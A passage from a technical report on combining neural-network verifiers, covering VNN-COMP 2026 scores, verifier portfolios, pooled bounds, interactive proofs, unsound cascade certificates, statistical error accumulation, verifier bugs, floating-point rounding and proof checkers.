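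A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time or returning no answer, and −150 for an incorrect result. Submitting an uncertain answer therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below one in sixteen. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which makes the highest possible total 2,400.

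| Tool | Score | Claims certified | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
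| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 |

Not all of these tools are sound verifiers. SobolBox samples the network's outputs to look for their extremes, and its developer calls its "no violation" answers "high-confidence but unsound". A team that wants proofs should exclude those 204 answers.

The scores don't show what a tool would add to the others, because a tool earns ten points for solving an instance whether it is the only one to solve it or every tool does. Ladner and colleagues don't publish a count of what the tools solved together, so the counts below were made for this report from their tables.

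On ACAS Xu, the best tool solved 186 instances. The other tools solved no additional ones, and at least two tools solved each of the 186. On LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about the stability of a drone's controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 instances, so the other tools again added none. But α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools to certify any of the 68 true claims.

Across the competition, α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 main benchmarks and in all six of the other benchmarks. In the remaining 11, it left 209 instances without a correct answer, about 6% of the main-benchmark total. Another tool could have added to what it solved only on those 209 instances.

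Vibecheck solved at least one instance that α,β-CROWN did not. On TinyImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, it solved 178 of 200 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 177. ACT may have made a larger gain on a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. It reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. If all of ACT's answers are right, it added 77 claims to α,β-CROWN's total. But the benchmark's designers had removed most pictures with known adversarial examples, so an incorrect proof could easily have gone unnoticed. On another benchmark, which contained eight false claims, ACT found one violation and was penalized on the other seven. A cautious team would want independent confirmation of the 77 additional proofs before relying on them.

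An instance can also count as "solved" when the claim isn't fully settled. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN certified 34 claims, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN must have certified at least one claim that Vibecheck reported as false, yet neither tool lost points. Under the rules, a counterexample that violates the claim only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count against a tool that certified the claim.

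These counts also depend on how the designers chose the instances. For CIFAR-100, a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, they removed pictures that a basic method called CROWN could certify. SuperSimple, a tool built on CROWN and one refinement of it, certified none of the remaining pictures. It would presumably have done much better on an unfiltered sample, though it might still have certified nothing that the stronger tools missed.

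### Verifier portfolios

A portfolio is a set of solvers with a rule for dividing computing time among them. The solvers may all run in parallel or run in sequence, as in the cascade, or the rule may pick one for each instance based on the network and the claim. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compared several verifiers on 79 networks as an ordinary user would run them, without the tuning that developers do before a competition. No single verifier was best on every instance, and the differences were large enough to suggest that a portfolio could be more efficient than any one tool.

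They measured each verifier's contribution partly with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what a member adds to a team over every order in which the team could be assembled. For the ten ACAS Xu claims, α,β-CROWN settles six if it comes first and adds five if it comes second, so its value is 5.5. PyRAT's value is (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5, and the two values add up to the team's ten claims.

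A tool can have a high Shapley value even when the team doesn't need it. Three tools each solve all 186 ACAS Xu instances when given the full 116 seconds. In a team of those three, each has a Shapley value of 62, yet the team could drop any two without losing a result. As with the idle verifier in the earlier table, the team needs a tool only if it solves instances that the others don't.

Many tools already combine several verification methods. NNV first searches for a counterexample, then tries a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where it can. Vibecheck combines several kinds of bounds with branch and bound. This may help explain why adding a second tool to a leading one so often gains little, since the leaders have adopted many of each other's methods.

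### Tests with known answers

On an ordinary benchmark, nobody can tell whether an unsolved instance is a true claim that the tools missed or a false one. In SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, 50 of the claims are known to be true before any verifier runs. Manino generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution, meaning an assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula, and 50 that have none. He then turned each formula into a small network so that the claim to be certified is true exactly when the formula has no solution.

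α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright and CORA each certified all 50 true claims. PyRAT certified 39, nnenum three and NNV none. PyRAT's result shows the effect of a time limit on a complete verifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the PyRAT developers' description of their tool as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". With an average limit of about 100 seconds, it left 11 claims uncertified.

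ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, tests verifiers by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Any claim true of the original is therefore true of the rewritten network, so a verifier that certifies the claim only for the original has missed a true claim. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94. The published totals don't separate the two kinds of network, so they don't show how many certificates each tool lost because of the rewriting.

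## Certifying more than the members certify separately

Under the union rule, a claim stays open if every member leaves it open. But a team can sometimes certify such a claim if its members share both their final answers and partial results, such as the range of some quantity inside the network.

### Two overlapping rectangles

Suppose a network outputs two numbers, u and v, and the claim is that u + v is always less than 4. The claim is true because both numbers always lie between 0 and 1. Verifier A has a tight bound for u and a loose one for v, while verifier B has the opposite:

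- A proves that 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 3.
- B proves that 0 ≤ u ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1.

On a graph, each verifier's ranges form a rectangle that contains every possible output. A's rectangle touches the unsafe region, where u + v is 4 or more, only at (1, 3), and B's touches it only at (3, 1). The network can't produce either output, but A can't rule out the first and B can't rule out the second, so neither certifies the claim. Since every possible output lies in both rectangles, the verifiers can pool their ranges and consider only the overlap, the square where u and v are both between 0 and 1. There u + v is at most 2, so the team can certify the claim.

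Pooling can help even when the members have identical coverage sets. If the only other claim is that u + v is less than 5, A and B each certify that claim alone, so the union rule gains nothing, while pooling certifies both claims. Predicting whether pooling will help requires knowing which unsafe points each member fails to rule out, and coverage sets don't record this. If both rectangles had contained (1, 3), pooling would have failed too.

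A pooled certificate requires more trust than one issued under the union rule, because it is valid only if A's bound on u and B's bound on v are both correct. A certificate under the union rule depends on a single member.

### Pooling constraints

Researchers in a field called abstract interpretation worked out the theory of pooling for ordinary programs. An analysis in this field follows a program using simplified descriptions of its values. If one analysis records only that a whole number is from 2 to 4, and another records only that it is odd, together they show that it is 3.

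In that example, comparing the analyses' final results was enough. *A Survey on Product Operators in Abstract Interpretation* (Cortesi, Costantini and Ferrara, 2013) quotes an observation by Patrick Cousot, a founder of the field, that running analyses side by side reveals no more than running them one after another and combining the conclusions. To reveal more, the analyses have to exchange information while they run, in a combination called a reduced product.

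In an example from *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers for Reduced-Product Domains* (2024), a program sets x to 5 and then adds 1. One analysis can record only ranges with odd endpoints, and the other only ranges with even endpoints.

| | Before adding 1 | After adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd endpoints | 5 to 5 | 5 to 7 |
| Even endpoints | 4 to 6 | 4 to 8 |
| Both, compared at the end | | 5 to 7 |
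| Both, with an exchange before adding 1 | 5 to 5 | 6 to 6 |

With the exchange, the second analysis starts from the fact that x is exactly 5, so it can record that the result is exactly 6.

Cortesi and colleagues note that each new combination of analyses needs its own exchange rule, which someone has to program. *The Reduced Product of Abstract Domains and the Combination of Decision Procedures* (Cousot, Cousot and Mauborgne, 2011) proposes exchanging information between two analyses at a time and repeating this, so that adding an analysis doesn't mean redesigning the whole system. Ten analyses still form 45 pairs, and exchanges between pairs can miss a contradiction among three analyses. Suppose three analyses report p ≠ q, q ≠ r and p ≠ r respectively, where p, q and r can each be only true or false. Any two of these reports are compatible, but all three together are impossible.

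*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies pooling to neural networks by combining linear and semidefinite relaxations. It covers changes to a picture whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, is limited. A large change to one value therefore leaves less room for changes to the others. Fast linear verifiers lose this connection because they enclose the allowed changes in a box. With n values, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the original picture as the limit allows, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture.

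SDP-CROWN keeps the slope of the linear bound and uses semidefinite reasoning to tighten its constant term. Suppose the point (x₁, x₂) lies within a distance of 1 from the origin, and the claim is that ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) stays below 1.5. The linear relaxation gives

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

Since x₁ + x₂ is at most √2, this bound is about 1.71, which is too high to certify the claim. The semidefinite step lowers the constant from 1 to about 0.71. This lowers the bound to about 1.41, the true maximum, which certifies the claim. For a single layer centred on zero, as here, the step can shrink the constant by a factor of at most √n. Chiu and colleagues have no such formula for deeper networks and rely on experiments.

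On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, the linear verifier α-CROWN certified 2.5% of 200 pictures, and a full semidefinite verifier would have taken too long to run. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, including at least 122 pictures that neither of the other two methods could certify in practice. Attacks showed that at most 72.5% of the pictures were robust.

α-CROWN is a weak comparison for this type of change, however. A crude method, which multiplies together limits on how much each layer can stretch a change, certified 47.5% in about a second. (Chiu and colleagues had trained the networks in a way that suits this method.) On the one small network where the full semidefinite verifier could run, it certified 53%, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN. Pooling is therefore most useful here when the stronger member is too slow to run.

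### Using another verifier's result

One verifier can also prove a lemma for another to use. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the first verifier proves that one part of a system guarantees some condition, and the second assumes that condition to prove the claim for the rest of the system.

For example, an insulin pump might contain a program that reads a glucose sensor and a neural network that sets the dose. The claim to be certified is that the pump never delivers more than 10 units an hour. A software verifier proves that the program passes on only readings between 40 and 400. A network verifier proves that the dose is at most 10 units for every reading in that range. Together these results establish the claim, even though the first verifier can't analyse the network and the second can't analyse the program.

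The two proofs must not depend on each other in a circle. If two programs each copy the other's output, each one's output is positive provided that the other's is. This doesn't prove that the outputs are positive, since both could be −1. The argument becomes valid if each assumption concerns an earlier moment. For example, if both outputs start at 1 and each program copies the other's previous output, both stay positive.

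In *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification*, Beyer and Wehrheim (2019) survey ways for software verifiers to exchange such results without merging the tools. In one example, a program has two counters, a and b, that start out equal. A loop adds 1 to both until a reaches some limit, and the claim is that a = b at the end. The useful lemma is that a = b at the start of every pass through the loop. A statement that holds at the start of every pass is called an invariant, and a verifier that can't find one may still be able to check one. This invariant holds before the first pass, and adding 1 to both counters preserves it. A verifier that checks this doesn't have to trust the tool that supplied the invariant.

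Passing an invariant from one tool to another extends what can be certified when the first tool can't complete the proof and the second can't find the invariant itself. If the first tool has already certified the claim, passing on its invariant only provides a second check. Beyer and Wehrheim describe one arrangement in which a verifier extracts a difficult loop as a small separate program, sends it to a tool that specialises in finding invariants, and uses the result to continue the proof.

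Verifiers can also divide the work. One that has checked a program for all inputs x ≤ 0 can pass on a description of what it has covered. Another tool then removes that part of the program, and an ordinary verifier checks the rest. Beyer and Wehrheim warn that this is unsound if the tools interpret the description differently. If the first verifier checked only x < 0 and the second treats zero as covered, neither checks x = 0 and the team may certify a false claim.

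### Covering every choice of pixels

The parts of a divided claim may overlap, as long as they together cover the whole claim. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoVerD, a verifier that uses overlapping parts to certify that a classifier keeps its label when an attacker changes any t pixels by any amount.

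A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of them, too many for an ordinary verifier to check one at a time. CoVerD therefore checks larger sets of pixels. If the label stays the same however 40 particular pixels vary, it also stays the same when any five of those 40 vary. CoVerD needs a collection of these larger sets such that every choice of five pixels lies inside at least one of them.

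For a picture with seven pixels and t = 2, there are 21 pairs to cover. Seven triples are enough:

| Triple | Pairs it covers |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 |
| 1, 4, 6 | 1–4, 1–6, 4–6 |
| 1, 5, 7 | 1–5, 1–7, 5–7 |
| 2, 4, 7 | 2–4, 2–7, 4–7 |
| 2, 5, 6 | 2–5, 2–6, 5–6 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3–4, 3–5, 4–5 |
| 3, 6, 7 | 3–6, 3–7, 6–7 |

Each pair appears exactly once, so seven certificates establish the claim for all 21 pairs. Six triples could cover at most 18 pairs.

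A triple is harder to certify than a pair because more pixels can vary at once. If the verifier fails on pixels 1, 4 and 6, the three pairs inside that triple may still be safe, so CoVerD checks them separately, for a total of ten checks. If every triple failed, there would be 28 checks, seven more than if CoVerD had started with the pairs. To avoid this, CoVerD first tests random sets of various sizes to estimate how often verification succeeds, then chooses the collection with the shortest predicted running time. It uses a fast, incomplete verifier called GPUPoly for most checks and a slower, complete one when GPUPoly fails on a set of only t pixels.

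The seven triples form the Fano plane, a geometric design. Such designs exist only for certain numbers of points, so CoVerD starts from one with too many points and deletes the surplus. For five pixels on an MNIST digit, one design has 1,508,598 points and the same number of sets. After the deletions, the sets contain about 46 pixels on average. CoVerD can start with about 1.5 million checks instead of 2.4 trillion.

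Shapira and colleagues found that CoVerD certified robust pictures 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor, Calzone, for t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for t = 5. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) made CoVerD faster still in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*. When GPUPoly checks a set of 46 pixels, it normally lets all 46 vary at once, even if the attacker can change only five. The new method counts only the t most harmful changes.

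In the researchers' example, a neuron has the value 3.95, and changes to its three inputs can lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three inputs can change, the lowest possible value is −12. If only two can change, it is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. This method in effect combines two relaxations, a box and a polytope (a shape with flat sides). Neither alone proves that the network's final output is never negative, and the box gives a lower bound of only −1. Their intersection gives a lower bound of 0.05, which proves the claim.

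The new bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Because CoVerD is complete, the extra speed lets it decide more cases only under a time limit, which here was five hours per picture. The bound still depends on dividing up the claim. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied it to whole pictures, with only one pixel allowed to change, it certified no pictures on four of the eight networks.

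### Combining certificates for two kinds of change

Suppose one certificate protects a CIFAR-10 picture when each of its 3,072 colour values changes by at most 1 unit, and another protects it when the changes to all the values add up to at most 49 units. Together they cover any change that meets either limit. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) shows that they sometimes cover much more.

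The result applies when the classifier is affine, meaning that each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The boundary between two labels is then flat. If both certified regions lie on the same side of it, so does every straight line segment between them. The two certificates therefore protect the regions' convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains both.

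In this example, the two regions by themselves contain every change of Euclidean length up to about 1.32, while their convex hull contains every change of length up to 7.

A ReLU network is only piecewise affine. The result holds if both certified regions lie within one affine piece, which a verifier must also check. If they extend beyond it, the boundary may bend, and an adversarial example may lie between the two regions. Croce and Hein therefore trained networks to have larger affine pieces around the training images.

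### Interactive proofs with one or two provers

The methods so far work because sound verifiers share their results. When the helpers may lie, a verifier can certify more by preventing them from communicating with each other.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time checks a claim by questioning a prover that has unlimited computing power but may be dishonest. The verifier chooses some of its questions at random. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one, and repetition makes that chance smaller.

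Such a conversation can replace a written certificate that nobody knows how to keep short, such as a proof that a logical formula has no solution (the problem inside Feng and Stiller's artificial models). Take the formula "x and y and not x". Writing 1 for true and 0 for false turns it into

g(x, y) = x · y · (1 − x),

which equals 1 for each solution and 0 for every other assignment. The formula has no solution exactly when g adds up to 0 over all four assignments. The prover can show this as follows:

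1. The prover sends s(x) = x(1 − x), which is the sum of g over both values of y.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 0. It then picks a random number, say 5, and computes s(5) = −20.
3. The prover sends g(5, y) = −20y.
4. The verifier checks that this expression adds up to −20 over y = 0 and y = 1. It picks another random number, say 3, and gets −20 × 3 = −60. It then computes g(5, 3) for itself and also gets −60.

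If the formula had a solution, the prover would have to send a false expression in the first step. Two different expressions of this simple kind agree at only a few values, so the false expression would almost certainly lead to a mismatch by the end. (Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number.) The conversation needs one round per variable, so a formula with 300 variables takes 300 rounds, even though it has 2^300 assignments.

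In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that one prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One prover is not enough for any problem outside PSPACE. In the same year, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two provers that can't communicate are enough for every problem in NEXP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has evidence, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

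Separation helps because it lets the verifier spot-check a document far too long to read. A single prover hears every question and can adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones, so there may be no fixed document behind them. With two provers, the verifier can ask the first for three entries and the second for one of the three, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so it has to answer as if from a fixed document. If any of the first prover's answers differs from that document, the verifier catches the difference at least a third of the time, and repetition makes detection almost certain. The document encodes the proof redundantly, so even one false step affects many entries.

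The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand. If they could also talk during the questioning, they would act as a single prover and the verifier would be limited to PSPACE again. Adding a third isolated prover doesn't extend the class beyond NEXP.

Every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXP. Most complexity theorists believe that NEXP is larger, which would mean that adding a second prover lets the verifier check more, but nobody has proved this. NEXP is known to be larger than NP, so two isolated provers can establish some claims that have no short written certificates. At least one of the two steps, from a written certificate to one prover or from one prover to two, must therefore extend what the verifier can check, but nobody has proved which.

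## Where combining certificates weakens the guarantee

The union rule is safe only if every certificate is sound and concerns the same system. A team breaks this condition if it combines certificates for different classifiers, lets small chances of error add up, or relies on a verifier with a bug. The team then appears to certify more than its best member does, but some of the extra certificates may be false.

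### A cascade of classifiers

The cascade that Maleki and Adibi tested ran several verifiers on one network. Other researchers have built cascades of several networks, each with its own verifier. These cascades run the networks in a fixed order and return the first certified label and its certificate. If no label is certified, they return the last network's label without a certificate.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that the cascade's certificates can be false even if every network's verifier is sound. Two simple classifiers are enough for a similar counterexample. Suppose the input is a single number, which an attacker can change by up to 1. Both networks answer "cat" below a threshold and "dog" above it, but the first network's threshold is 0 and the second's is 3. Each verifier certifies its network's answer if the input is more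 than 1 away from that network's threshold.

| Input | First network | Second network | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | dog, no certificate | cat, certified | cat, certified |
| 1.2 | dog, certified | cat, certified | dog, certified |

The two inputs are only 0.7 apart, so an attacker can turn the certified "cat" into "dog". Yet the networks' own certificates are all true, since the second network does answer "cat" everywhere within 1 of 0.5, and the first does answer "dog" everywhere within 1 of 1.2. But moving from 0.5 to 1.2 makes the cascade switch from the second network's answer to the first's. Neither certificate covers that switch, because each applies to a single network and nobody has verified the cascade as a classifier in its own right.

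Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack. The attack picks a network whose label for the original picture differs from the cascade's, then searches for a small change to the picture that makes this network, but no earlier one, issue a certificate. The researchers ran the attack in fifteen tests on published cascades of two to seven networks. The table shows four tests and counts only pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

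| Pictures | ε | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

The last column is only an upper limit on the cascade's true robustness. To save time, the attack replaced each verifier with an estimate of whether that verifier would succeed. With the real verifiers in the second test, the share fell from 7.67% to 4.93%.

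Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade under attack almost always does worse than its best member's certified share. Their results show this in seven of the eight MNIST tests but in none of the seven CIFAR-10 tests. The CIFAR-10 cascades may be more robust than any single member, but their certificates don't establish this.

Voting is a sound alternative. Each network votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. The result is certified only if the winner's certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus any one rival's certified votes. Only networks without a certificate can switch their votes within the allowed changes, so the winner would still win even if all of them switched to the strongest rival.

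This rule requires the networks to certify overlapping sets of inputs. In an example from Mangal and colleagues, three networks each certify 50 of 100 pictures, and 75 pictures have certificates for the right label from two networks. The vote certifies all 75. If the networks each certified 33 different pictures, the vote would certify none, because each of those pictures would have one certified vote against two uncertified ones. On realistic data, the researchers found it difficult to improve on single networks with this method.

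### Small chances of error add up

Even certificates for the same classifier can weaken each other if each may be wrong by chance. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of a picture, is an example. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is more than one half, the vote keeps its label for every change with a Euclidean length below

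σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the verifier estimates it from a sample. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies all get the label "cat". If p were below 0.9931, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. The verifier can therefore use 0.9931 as a lower bound for p, with error probability α = 0.001. For σ = 0.5, it certifies every change up to length 1.23. The certificate holds with probability 1 − α, meaning that the procedure overstates the safe length at most 0.1% of the time.

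Suppose a team runs this test ten times with fresh noise and keeps the best result. That result overstates the safe length if any of the ten runs does, which is up to ten times as likely as with a single run. The same is true of ten different statistical methods under the union rule, since one method's error is enough to certify a false claim.

| Error allowed per certificate | Best of ten, independent errors | Best of ten, any dependence |
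|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | at most 50% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | at most 5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | at most 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | at most 0.1% |

If each of k certificates has an error probability of at most α, the best of them can in general have an error probability of up to kα. To keep the total at α, each certificate must meet the limit α/k. This works even if the errors are dependent, because the probability that at least one certificate is wrong is never more than the sum of their error probabilities. The team has to fix k in advance and include failed runs in it, or it will understate the error.

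For smoothing, the correction shortens the certified length only slightly. With ten runs, each must use α = 0.0001, which lowers the bound on p to 0.9908 and the certified length from 1.23 to 1.18. The same correction applies to a long list of claims. At α = 0.001, a list of 10,000 pictures could contain ten false certificates on average. To be 99.9% sure that the list contains none, the team would divide α by 10,000, and the certified length in the example would fall to 1.07.

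Even with a correction of this kind, the team cannot choose a different noise level σ for each picture. Each σ defines a different smoothed classifier, so picking the best σ for each picture repeats the cascade's mistake.

A majority vote limits the error without dividing α by k. Matteo Gasparin and Aaditya Ramdas (2024) studied this in *Merging Uncertainty Sets via Majority Vote* for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α. For example, if several diagnostic programs each list the diseases a patient could have, the merged list keeps every disease that appears on more than half of the lists.

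Gasparin and Ramdas proved that the merged list omits the true answer with probability at most 2α, whatever the number of lists. With k lists, on average at most kα of them omit the true answer. The vote fails only if at least k/2 of them omit it. If that happened with probability greater than 2α, the average would exceed kα.

In the worst case, a majority vote weakens the guarantee. Suppose three programs each omit the true disease for 10% of patients, and whenever one program omits it, exactly one other does too. The vote then fails for 15% of patients. If the programs' errors were independent, it would fail for only 2.8%. A team that can't show the errors are independent has to report 15%.

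### Verifiers that certify false claims

Bugs have no stated error rate, so a team has to look for them with claims whose answers it already knows. An ordinary benchmark can miss a bug. Zhou and colleagues report that in the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou certified every claim in a benchmark of vision transformers. No participant had refuted any of the claims, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

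SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted faults, exposes such errors. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 29 of the benchmark's 206 hidden faults as absent. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but haven't found the exact cause. The ten false certificates that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had in common came from how their shared library handled average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of values with its average. The library treated neighbouring blocks as if they never overlapped or left gaps, and gave no warning when they did.

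The results for each network show how different teams would have done:

| Team | False certificates |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN alone | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN or Marabou 2023 | 39 |
| At least two of the three | 10 |

Under the union rule, Marabou's 29 errors add to α,β-CROWN's 10 because they occur on different networks. Diversity adds false certificates here for the same reason it adds true ones. Requiring two certificates removes Marabou's errors but not those that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share.

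A test made up only of false claims can't distinguish a careful verifier from one that never certifies anything. Kaulen and colleagues report that every claim in the SoundnessBench section of the 2025 competition was false, so a tool could avoid errors there by never issuing a certificate. The original benchmark guards against this by including 260 claims with no planted fault. On one type of network, α,β-CROWN certified up to 45% of these and the 2023 version of Marabou only 7.5%. Nobody knows how many of the 260 are true, but SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from logical formulas, has 50 claims known to be true and 50 known to be false.

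In the 2026 competition, eight tools gave a combined 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 of these, NeuralSAT gave 94, and α,β-CROWN and CORA gave one each. The published totals don't show how many were false certificates. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples, a much less dangerous fault than a false certificate.

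The competition also can't catch every false certificate, because it accepts a certificate unless another tool refutes it. On a benchmark of image generators, α,β-CROWN proved eight claims, refuted twelve and left one open. SobolBox, which only samples the network's outputs, got full points for certifying nine. At least one of those nine must be a claim that α,β-CROWN either left open or refuted only within the rounding tolerance. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will look into scoring each tool against known answers where they exist.

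### The new counterexample rule

A refutation can be wrong too. Before 2026, the competition allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the claim's limits by a small amount, which changed the claim itself. Suppose a network returns its input x, and the claim is that the output stays below 1.00005 for every x from 0 to 1. The claim is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could submit x = 1.0001 as a counterexample. The organisers could then have to accept both a correct proof of the claim and a false counterexample to it.

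Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to lie exactly within the stated limits. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment and ignore the output the tool reported. If the recomputed output violates the claim exactly, the counterexample counts against any tool that certified the claim. A violation that falls only within the rounding tolerance, as on the cruise-control benchmark, does not count against the other tools.

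This stops a tolerance from turning a true claim into a false one. It doesn't settle every borderline case, because the recomputed output is itself rounded. On a different computer, the same input might fall on the other side of the limit.

### Rounding as a shared blind spot

Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only about seven significant digits. Each operation rounds its result, so the order of addition matters. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterward gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore produce different scores.

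*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a proof that rounding invalidates. The function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. But in 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would correctly prove that the mathematical function never decreases, but the proof would not hold for the program.

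If all the verifiers assume exact arithmetic, they can all certify the same false claim about the deployed program. Requiring them to agree doesn't help, even if they use different relaxations and share no code. At least one verifier needs to account for rounding. PyRAT's developers, for example, say it does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding also affects a verifier's own calculations, so a bound very close to zero may have the wrong sign.

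Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code written in C. They knew all the right answers in advance, either by construction or from exhaustive testing. (A single 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can try them all.)

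On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the cases, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The tools also couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Adding one of them to a team would address the shared blind spot, but under the union rule it would also add many errors.

### Checking proofs with a small program

A team can use an unreliable verifier safely if the verifier has to write down its proof and a simpler program checks it. Solvers for logical formulas already work this way. If a solver reports that a formula has a solution, it can supply the solution for anyone to check. If it reports that there is none, it can supply a list of small steps that end in a contradiction. For example, take a formula that requires all four of these conditions:

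1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof has two further lines:

5. x (from lines 1 and 2)
6. contradiction (from lines 5, 3 and 4)

To check line 5, the program assumes that x is false. Line 1 then requires y to be true, and line 2 requires it to be false, so x has to be true. The program checks line 6 the same way. Since x is true, line 3 requires y to be true, and line 4 requires it to be false. The program never has to search, because each line lists the earlier lines it depends on. This makes the program small enough for people to prove it correct. The proofs it checks can be enormous, but that only makes checking slower.

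With such a checker, the union rule no longer requires every solver to be sound. A team can run any number of untrusted solvers and accept a result only if the checker accepts its proof. Soundness then depends entirely on the checker, so the team may want to use two and accept a proof only if both accept it.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. AI agents wrote all its code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications, which state what each program must do. For most types of proof, the agents wrote two checkers with separate data structures and correctness proofs. One comes from Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The other is a faster program that the agents verified with Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust.

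Verus relies on a solver called z3, which the system isn't supposed to trust. To avoid a circular argument, Philipp had the checkers certify every z3 answer that Verus needed to verify the three fast checkers. Including the answers for 17 example programs, there were 3,726, and the system certified them all. Each certificate passed at least one checker whose correctness doesn't depend on Verus. The checking took about as long as the original verification.

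The project also found errors in five solvers and three older proof checkers. One checker, drat-trim, treated numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8. Given a formula that required variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, it found a contradiction about variable 8 and accepted a proof that the formula had no solution. In November 2026, Philipp reported this and other errors to the tools' maintainers, some of whom fixed theirs within three days.

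Producing proofs is not yet standard among neural-network verifiers. Zhou and colleagues note that proof-producing methods exist but are tied to particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### What a checked proof can miss

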